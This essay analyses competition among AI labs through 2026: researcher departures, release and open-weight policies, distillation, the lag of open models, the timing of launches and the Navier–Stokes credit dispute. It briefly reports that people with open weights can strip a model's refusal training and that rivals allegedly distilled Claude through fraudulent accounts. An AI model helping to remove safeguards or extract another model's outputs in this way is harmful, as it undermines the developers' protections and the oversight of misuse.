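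Departures can also interrupt a lab's work, although DeepMind's troubles in 2026 had other causes too. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines, and in June Google lost Shazeer to OpenAI and the AlphaFold scientist John Jumper to Anthropic. Three DeepMind engineers said the delays happened because the lab had given programming too little priority. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, long before those departures. Frustration at being behind then drove people away, so the delays may have caused some of the departures. The engineers also described burnout, and one had long worked 60-hour weeks to try to catch up.

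Google still recovered quickly. Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's general rankings in November, five months after Shazeer left. Some of the researchers who left may have contributed to the model, since Google said in the summer that it had already begun training Gemini 4. Even so, a lab of DeepMind's size can evidently lose several of its most famous researchers and still produce a leading model.

Keeping researchers costs the richest companies little relative to their other spending. If Meta spent $1 billion a year on its best-paid researchers, it would be spending less than 1% of its planned capital spending. Smaller labs cannot pay as much, and raising pay for only a few people can cause resentment. According to OODA Loop, Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because doing so would be unfair to equally talented employees whom Meta hadn't approached.

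When researchers move between labs, they seem to help labs that are behind more than they slow the labs they leave. This narrows the gap between the labs, but it makes the best models improve faster only if the newcomers' knowledge leads to something their old lab didn't already have.

### Leaving over safety

Some researchers leave because they disagree with how a lab handles dangerous technology. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI for this reason and created another frontier lab. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had become less important to the company than products. He joined Anthropic later that month. A researcher who moves because of safety concerns brings skills that may help a competitor advance as well as be careful.

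Some researchers leave because they object to how their lab's models will be used. Alex Turner, of DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June 2026 over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. He had spent months arguing against it inside the company.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention. He had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, relaying the Wall Street Journal. He thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but had come to believe that no company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave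 up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would have to cut corners later if the race continued.

Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

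What leavers lose depends mainly on when they go. Labs pay researchers partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over time. In a typical four-year grant, someone who has passed the minimum period keeps:

shares kept = shares granted × (months worked / 48)

Anthropic employees had to stay six months before any of their shares vested, according to Coxon, who left after four months with none. Under a typical grant, two more months would have given him an eighth of his shares. Those who leave after two years keep half, but the half they give up may be worth far more than the whole grant was when they joined. Even after their shares vest, many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of them until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

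Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to promise never to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose about $1.7 million. After the terms became public, Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares.

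Coxon still owned OpenAI shares when he resigned from Anthropic. In November he called them "blood money" at a Stanford event but said he liked money. After a few days of ridicule, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He also told the Stanford audience he might have had more influence by staying to do safety research, as NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports, and did not rule out returning to a lab.

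## What labs release, publish and keep secret

When researchers change jobs, they take some of their lab's methods with them. A lab has more control over who may use its models and how much it reveals about how it made them.

### Four levels of access

| Policy | Who can use the model | Can the lab still withdraw it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and a few invited testers | Yes | GPT-4 in autumn 2022 |
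| Selected customers | Organisations the lab has checked | Yes | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| General access | Anyone who signs up, through an app or a programming interface (API) | Yes | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Open weights | Anyone with powerful enough computers | No | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |

Under the first three policies, the model stays on computers the lab controls. Customers send it text and get text back, but never see its parameters. With open weights, anyone can download the parameters, run the model privately and retrain it.

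Many labs release the weights of some models and keep others closed. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, two days before it launched GPT-5 as a closed model. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 141 and GPT-5 at 150 on its capabilities index, a gap of roughly eight months at the recent rate of progress. Google similarly releases open Gemma models but keeps Gemini closed. A lab can attract developers this way without giving away its main product.

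A lab can publish a model without publishing the method that made it. People who download a model's parameters, or weights, can run it but could not make another like it, because the file doesn't contain the training data, the training code or the results of failed experiments. DeepMind did the reverse in 2022, when it published a paper on how to balance a model's size against its training data. Rivals soon used its findings, but DeepMind never released Chinchilla, the model it had trained to test the idea. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes the weights, data and code of its Olmo models. The weights are enough for a business that only wants to run a model, but a rival lab may learn more from the method because it can apply it to a larger model.

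### How the labs defend their policies

The best argument for withholding a model is that a lab can release it later but cannot recall a released model. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence that people had misused the smaller ones.

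Anthropic defends selective access by arguing that some knowledge helps both defenders and attackers. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos "relaxes certain of those domain-specific safeguards for vetted individuals and organizations". A vetted hospital security team, for example, can use the model to look for weaknesses in its own network, though the model would refuse to help a stranger do the same.

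OpenAI argued for general access when it launched its first API in June 2020, saying that sales would pay for research and that it could cut off customers who misused the model. Because it could not predict every use of its models, OpenAI wrote, "it feels inherently safer to release them via an API". Altman added in 2023 that releasing successive models gives society time to adapt, through "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration".

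In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Zuckerberg argued that open models should be "significantly safer since the systems are more transparent", and that customers could keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier. DeepSeek's Liang defended openness on more competitive grounds, telling 36Kr in 2024 that the "moats created by closed source are temporary" and that a company's lasting advantage lies in its team.

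These arguments suit the companies that make them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models, while Zuckerberg pointed out in his essay that Meta did not. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which doesn't sell models, accepts parts of both positions. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it says open models offer privacy and low cost, and allow research that closed models don't. But it warns that a developer cannot monitor downloaded copies or ban their users, and that people with the weights can often easily remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

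### Meta's changes of course

Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. Llama 2 followed in July with a licence that let most businesses use it for free. A year later, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B with open weights alongside Zuckerberg's essay. Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model to match GPT-4, more than a year after GPT-4's release, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML.

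Zuckerberg became more cautious about releasing open models after the poor reception of Llama 4. In his July 2025 letter on superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On 7 April 2026, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reported that Meta planned to "eventually" offer open versions of its new models. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model the next day. It released one model with open weights, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August, and Zuckerberg urged the United States to lower barriers for open models, according to Hindustan Times.

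Meta also had more to lose than before from giving its models away. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that doing so did not undercut Meta's revenue. By 2026 the company was spending over $100 billion a year on data centres and other equipment, and Muse Spark scored about five points higher on the capabilities index than GLM-5.1, a leading open model from the Chinese lab Z.ai. Giving Muse Spark away would have given competitors a better model than they could download elsewhere.

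### Restricted versions and staged launches

Anthropic gave only a few organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In June it released the next version in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, went on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so the safeguards protect Anthropic's business as well as the public.

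Anthropic kept the split when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The stricter version blocks some harmless requests from honest users, because Anthropic set its filters to avoid missing dangerous ones. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 directly. Other business customers could use it indirectly through Claude Security, which uses Mythos to find weaknesses in their code and suggest repairs.

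Two days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in stages. Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's safety framework, which means it may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave access to organisations in its Daybreak programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API customers "in the coming days". Only a small group of trusted testers could use its most powerful cyber capabilities.

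Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the first customers were meant to use the time to fix weaknesses in their systems. Most organisations need more than a few days to do that. The continuing limit on Astra's cyber capabilities could give them months, but only until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model.

### How rivals catch up

Rivals can learn a lot from a release even if the lab doesn't publish its methods. The release proves that something is possible, and papers, demonstrations and the model's behaviour offer clues about how it works. Epoch cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several labs released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. DeepSeek released R1 four months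 after the preview version of o1.

A lab that knows how a rival built its model still needs time and compute to match it. Epoch points out that a rival that fully understood a new model on launch day might need another three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not let them skip most of the research.

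Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities more directly. In the original technique, a "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that a "teacher" gives to the next token:

error = −Σ p(teacher) × ln p(student), added up over all possible tokens

An outsider usually sees only the teacher's text. It therefore trains the student to predict the tokens the teacher actually wrote:

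error = −ln p(student gives to the teacher's token)

Distillation works like pretraining, but the training text consists of examples of a better model solving problems. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97%, and 62% on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 72%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science, where random guessing would earn 25%. Mathematical technique seems to transfer more easily than broad knowledge.

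In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same length, DeepSeek's exchanges would total only about one billion tokens, while its own distillation of R1 took about four billion. If the accusation is right, distilling Claude could have helped MiniMax a great deal, but it probably helped DeepSeek much less.

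Google has complained of similar behaviour. Fast Company Middle East reports that one user allegedly sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract its reasoning. Cheap subscriptions make this harder to prevent. SemiAnalysis, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, calculated that a $200 monthly plan could buy $11,726 worth of Claude Opus 5.5 at API prices, but only $2,460 worth of Fable 5.2.

Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation could make up for having several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. A student model still needs its own reinforcement learning to handle long tasks, and it cannot copy a capability that the teacher model's owner withholds.

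Product ideas are the easiest to copy because everyone can see them. In December 2024, Google launched Deep Research, a feature that searched the web at length and wrote a report. OpenAI and Perplexity launched products with the same name the following February. Neither needed Google's model or training method, since each could build the feature around existing models.

### How far behind are open models?

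The lag of open models behind closed ones gives a rough idea of how long a closed lab's lead lasts. Epoch has measured this lag for general capability and cybersecurity, and AISI has measured it for cybersecurity.

| Measurement | Open models studied | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, general capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
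| AISI, cybersecurity | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch, cybersecurity | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the scores many times, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap of eight index points implies a similar lag, since the best closed models gain about 14 points a year and would take almost seven months to gain eight.

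The increase from three months to four is too small to establish a trend, especially as the second period lasted only five months. Both figures may also be too low. Epoch notes that closed labs sometimes don't release their best models, and that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones.

When AISI tested models on 70 short cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected company. It tested only two open models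 for this comparison and made no special effort to bring out their full ability.

The apparent narrowing since 2025 may not have lasted. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber capability by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave the 6-to-7-month lag in October. The Decoder reports that a joint British and American test also found Moonshot's Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at exploiting weaknesses in Chrome, and suggests that distillation may be part of the reason. That would make sense if Kimi had learned from closed models that refused such work.

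The lag between open and closed models measures how long open models took to reach an old standard, and the current frontier may be much further away. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used there, while the best closed model, Fable 5, already scored 60. By mid-November, five months after Fable 5's release, Mowshowitz had not seen an open model in its class.

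Many customers do not need the most capable model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on tasks that both models solved every time. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A closed lab can therefore keep its lead and still lose much of its income from tasks that open models can also do.

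### Launches in the same week

Rivals often release models within days of each other. Most of the dates below come from Epoch's table of models, and those for November 2026 from TecAdmin's roundup, which lists Gemini 4 Carbon under 10 November.

| Date | Releases |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 and the first Claude |
| 5–7 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 and gpt-oss on the same day, then GPT-5 |
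| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex |
| 23–24 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, then DeepSeek-V4 |
| 1–3 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, then GPT-6 Astra |
| 9–17 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon, Qwen4-Max and GPT-6.2 Astra |

Labs release so many models that some of these dates would fall close together by chance. If each of L labs releases r models a year on random days, the expected number of pairs from different labs within d days of each other is:

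pairs per year = L(L − 1)/2 × r² × (2d + 1)/365

If five labs each made eight releases a year on random dates, about nine pairs of releases from different labs would fall within two days of each other, including nearly two pairs on the same day. Labs also avoid weekends and holidays, which pushes these numbers up. A list of close releases chosen because they look striking is therefore poor evidence that labs time their launches in response to one another.

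TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both planned to announce their models at 10 a.m. on 5 February, and that Anthropic moved its announcement forward by 15 minutes. This suggests that Anthropic was paying close attention to a competitor, but a 15-minute change does not affect the pace of AI development.

In December 2025, after Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, and The Verge reported that the company had moved up the release of GPT-5.2. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the code red was not the reason the model came out that week. Even if competition did change the date, OpenAI could not have trained a new frontier model in the three weeks between the two launches. A lab can respond to a rival within days only by releasing something it has nearly finished, perhaps with less testing.

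### Fewer published methods

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and mix of training data. But in its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, design, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share so much.

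The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay papers of strategic importance to generative AI by six months. The average score on Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers out of 100 for what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The index's researchers had changed some of their criteria, so the decline is only partly due to a change in the companies' behaviour.

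Labs still publish long documents, but their subject has changed. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, mostly on tests of the model's behaviour, risks and capabilities. Its account of training data and methods takes up less than a page. It mentions public web pages, private datasets and text from other models, but not the number of parameters or the amount of compute, so outsiders learn very little about how to build the model.

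A lab that keeps its own research secret can still use what others publish. OpenAI can learn from DeepSeek's papers, while DeepSeek gets much less from OpenAI. A lab that publishes more may gain reputation and recruits, but it also helps its competitors.

### Models the public cannot use

Labs have long had better models than those available to the public. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. It announced the reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Anthropic's Fable 5 came about two months after Mythos Preview. These delays do not show that the wait for new models is getting longer.

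The gap has grown more clearly in some subjects. In 2023, paying customers could use much the same GPT-4 as everyone else, but in 2026 a Fable customer and a Mythos customer could get answers of very different quality to the same cybersecurity question. Safety testing can also widen the gap. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to do more tests, which left the public with older models for longer.

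Release delays matter more to rivals as models become useful for AI research. A lab can use an unreleased model to help develop its successor, while competitors cannot distil it and may not know how good it is.

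## Whether rivalry makes AI advance faster

Labs watch one another closely and often react to a rival's release. That doesn't settle whether AI would improve more slowly without the competition.

Some journalists think rivalry sped up the generative AI boom. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) claims that generative AI might not have taken off so quickly without the two companies' intense rivalry. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) argues that the split between the two companies has led to a race towards ever more powerful models.

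Another view is that compute and ideas set the pace, whoever supplies them. Epoch AI comes closest to this position, though it has not claimed that rivalry is irrelevant. It explains progress mainly by growing investment in chips, power and data, and it links the recent acceleration to a new way of training models.

Others think rivalry wastes effort because labs hide their results and repeat one another's work. Mathematicians have made this complaint most clearly, after a dispute in September 2026 over who deserved credit for an AI-generated proof. Competition might both raise spending on AI research and waste part of the money.

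### The timing of ChatGPT

In mid-November 2022, rumours about Anthropic's unreleased chatbot, Claude, reached OpenAI. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Altman immediately ordered employees to rush out a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, a reprint of the Reuters investigation, reports that before the rumour, some OpenAI employees were working on a "super-assistant" while co-founder John Schulman was building a separate chat interface. OpenAI officials had considered launching the assistant in March 2023 alongside GPT-4. GPT-4 came out on 14 March, so the rumour seems to have brought OpenAI's chatbot forward by about 15 weeks. This estimate is rough because OpenAI might have changed its plan anyway.

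People inside OpenAI could know what Altman ordered and when, and what the earlier plan had been, but not whether Google or Anthropic would have started the boom instead or whether a chatbot launched in March would have been as popular. They also spoke to Reuters more than three years later, when OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. However, The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI staff received a sudden order in mid-November to release a chatbot, partly because the company feared that a rival would do so first. The two reports may share sources, but the earlier one makes it less likely that people misremembered the rush.

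OpenAI rushed to release a product, ChatGPT, rather than a more capable model. ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and OpenAI had finished training the stronger GPT-4 in August. If the rush made AI advance faster, it did so through the investment and new competitors that followed. If every later step would otherwise have come 15 weeks later, the best models would now score about four points lower on the capabilities index, based on the recent rate of about 14 points a year.

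Anthropic's restraint in holding Claude back did not prevent a race, because a rumour about an unreleased model was enough to make OpenAI act.

### Google's and OpenAI's "code reds"

Competition from ChatGPT clearly made Google release a chatbot sooner. Google had demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had been reluctant to release it widely, partly for fear of damaging its reputation. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, moved several teams onto AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March.

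Google took much longer to build a leading model. In Epoch AI's table of index scores, its best model of 2023, Gemini 1.0 Pro, scored 117 that December, nine points below GPT-4. No Google model led the table until Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, 27 months after the code red. In an emergency, a company can change its release plans within weeks, but it takes years to improve its training methods and data centres.

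OpenAI declared its own code red on 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google launched Gemini 3 Pro. In a memo, Altman told staff to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. OpenAI postponed work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on Pulse, a feature that prepares a daily briefing for each user. Ten days later Altman said that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's business less than he had feared. He later said he expected to declare a code red once or twice a year.

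The memo mostly moved people from one product to another. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December, and it scored 155.1 on the index, compared with 155.0 on Epoch's trend line. The match is less striking because Epoch included that model when fitting the line, but a large burst of progress would still have put the score well above the line.

Reuters, cited by The Indian Express, also reported that Amodei moved Anthropic's researchers towards reasoning models around late 2024, after he saw OpenAI's early success with them. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Three people familiar with the matter described the change to Reuters. It is better evidence than a code red that rivalry affects capability, because it concerns how a lab trained its models. But Anthropic was following a competitor, so the change helped it catch up and could raise the frontier only once it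 had done so.

### When progress sped up

The best models have improved faster since 2024. Epoch measured the change by splitting the data at a date and by splitting the models into two kinds.

| Models compared | Gain on the capabilities index |
|---|---|
| Best models before April 2024 | about 8 points a year |
| Best models after April 2024 | about 15 points a year |
| Best non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 points a year |
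| Best reasoning models since September 2024 | 14 points a year |

The figures for before and after April 2024 come from an Epoch AI analysis that goes back to December 2021, and its scores for pre-2023 models are very uncertain. The figures for reasoning and non-reasoning models use data up to September 2026.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. It fitted different curves to the early data and checked how well each predicted the scores of later models. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. On these three, the best predictions generally came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as the other.

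The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that labs have not trained their models for such conditions, although it also had little early data for the benchmark. The measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. Competition for programming customers may have helped direct research toward these areas, even if a new training method made the gains possible.

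The timing of progress fits poorly with the idea that rivalry alone drives it. In 2023 Google was in an emergency, Musk founded xAI and investors put billions into new labs. Yet the highest score on the index barely moved, from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. If competition quickly affected the frontier, the effect should have appeared that year.

A supporter of the rivalry explanation can reply that new money takes time to become chips and trained models. OpenAI also had no close competitor in 2023, so it may have felt little need to release anything better until Anthropic overtook it. It then regained the lead in six weeks. But at least some of the ideas behind the acceleration came from work on reasoning that OpenAI did while it was comfortably ahead. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al.), which OpenAI published in May 2023,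 showed that rewarding each correct step in a mathematical solution worked better than rewarding only the right final answer. OpenAI's first reasoning model came out 16 months later.

### Chips, power and the limits on racing

If chips and electricity limit progress, a lab that wants to go faster must take them from someone else or wait for suppliers to produce more. A March 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that total AI chip memory bandwidth, the rate at which all the chips together can read data from their memory, was growing 4.1-fold a year. Competition mostly determines which lab gets the new chips and how much it pays over a few months, but over several years, competing labs' orders can lead manufacturers and power companies to build more.

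In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined whether shortages of compute, power or data would stop AI scaling before 2030, and judged that labs could probably overcome each of them. Rivalry could therefore still affect the pace, because someone has to decide to pay for the expansion. The labs' spending on compute has grown enormously, but so has customer demand, and it is hard to separate investment that meets this demand from investment driven by fear of a rival.

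A lab with fewer chips can evidently stay ahead of one with more. Google controlled the most AI computing power in April 2026, by Epoch's count, yet its models had led the index for only 39 days since February 2024. Google uses many of those chips for other products and rents some to competitors, so its total overstates the computing power available for Gemini.

### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. By June 2026, the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

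These figures include cases where a lab replaces its own top model, so the top model can change often even while one lab leads most of the time. Epoch's September 2026 table also has 17 changes between February 2024 and June 2026, but in eight of them one OpenAI model replaced another, and the lead passed between labs in only nine. OpenAI held the lead for 668 of the 831 days, or about 80%.

Rivals took the lead from OpenAI four times in this period and lost it after 40, 84, 16 and 23 days. A lab can't train a new frontier model in 16 days. OpenAI regained the lead in April 2025 with o3, which it had announced in December 2024, before Google released the model that o3 overtook. Competition may have made OpenAI launch such models sooner, but OpenAI must have begun most of the research before it lost the lead.

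Small errors in the scores can also create or remove a change of leader. In the September table, Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro by 162.5 points to 161.7. An earlier version of Epoch's data put Fable behind, 161.0 to 161.3. Epoch's 90% ranges for the two models overlap almost completely.

### What if the leading lab disappeared?

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much one lab adds to the pace. Suppose that the leader's best model has 167 points and the runner-up's has 165, about the gap in September 2026, and that the best models gain 15 points a year. If the leader vanished, the frontier would fall back by:

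delay = gap / yearly gain = (167 − 165) / 15 = 0.13 years

That is about seven weeks. By November the delay would have been roughly zero, because Mowshowitz found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models level on the index. Removing every American lab would have a larger effect. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months.

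The table below measures past gaps in the same way, using Epoch's September scores to show how long another lab took to release a model that scored at least as high as one of OpenAI's leading models.

| OpenAI model | Released | First model from another lab to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 50 weeks |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 weeks |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31 weeks |
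| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 15 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 7 weeks |

The figure for o3 depends on a very small difference in scores. Twelve weeks later, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3's score, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Even so, losing OpenAI would apparently have delayed progress at the frontier much more in 2023 than in 2026, because its rivals are now closer to it.

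All these estimates assume that the other labs would have spent the same amount and made the same discoveries without OpenAI. This assumption is the crux of the disagreement. If rivals spend heavily because they fear the leader, removing it would slow them down as well, and the delay would grow every year. After a given number of years, the delay in reaching the level that the old frontier would have reached is:

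delay = (gap + (old yearly gain − new yearly gain) × years) / new yearly gain

Suppose the remaining labs relaxed and improved by 12 points a year instead of 15. After two years they would be 8 points behind the old trend, the original 2-point gap plus 3 points for each year. That is a delay of eight months at their new pace, compared with seven weeks if they had kept up their old one. If they instead hired the leader's researchers, took over its chips and improved by 16 points a year, they would close the 2-point gap in two years and then move ahead of the old trend.

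If only one lab disappeared, the others would probably maintain most of their spending, because they would still have chips, customers and competitors. A single surviving lab might behave very differently. It could sell its existing models for longer and would have less reason to make risky investments, although it might still invest heavily if it expected automated research to be very profitable. The effect of losing one of several competitors is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if competition ended.

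The assumption about discoveries is also doubtful. Rivals caught up with OpenAI's o1 partly because it had shown them that reasoning models worked. Without OpenAI, Anthropic might not have changed direction in late 2024, and another lab might have taken much longer than 15 weeks to reach the same level. But several groups were studying similar methods, so someone else may have been close to the same discovery.

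### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether, under these equations, a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer, and in September 2026 OpenAI said its AI had found the answer.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had spent about a year on a related problem involving the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the friction inside a fluid. Buckmaster called the work a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. The two used Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, on 15 August they found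 a singularity in a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it. A week later they checked the result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. They did not publish at once because Buckmaster thought the AI-written proof was horrendous and wanted to rewrite it.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that on 1 September the company heard a rumour that two of the Clay problems had been solved. OpenAI had been training a powerful new model since 28 August. Inspired by the rumour and the model's early results, the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Clay problems. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem without an outside force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. Around 10,000 agents worked at the same time in the group that found a solution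 on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started.

The day OpenAI announced the result, Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* reported Buckmaster's complaints. He had asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from his and Alpöge's drafts in Codex. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer when he asked again about training. He also said that OpenAI had suggested he write a paper that credited its model and left out Alpöge's name. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, denied asking him to leave Alpöge out.

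OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out. Scientific American reports Bubeck's claim that OpenAI's model solved the Euler problem by totally different means. It also reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed a method similar to the pair's. Outsiders cannot determine whether the pair's work influenced OpenAI's models without seeing the training data.

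The rumour almost certainly made OpenAI start when it did. OpenAI says so in its own account, and Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* gives the same explanation. Willison, a software developer, thinks OpenAI saw an opportunity to demonstrate its latest model. OpenAI might well have tried the same problems a few weeks later even without the rumour, since it already had the model and wanted to test it. The case supports the claim that rivalry speeds up AI development, although perhaps only by weeks.

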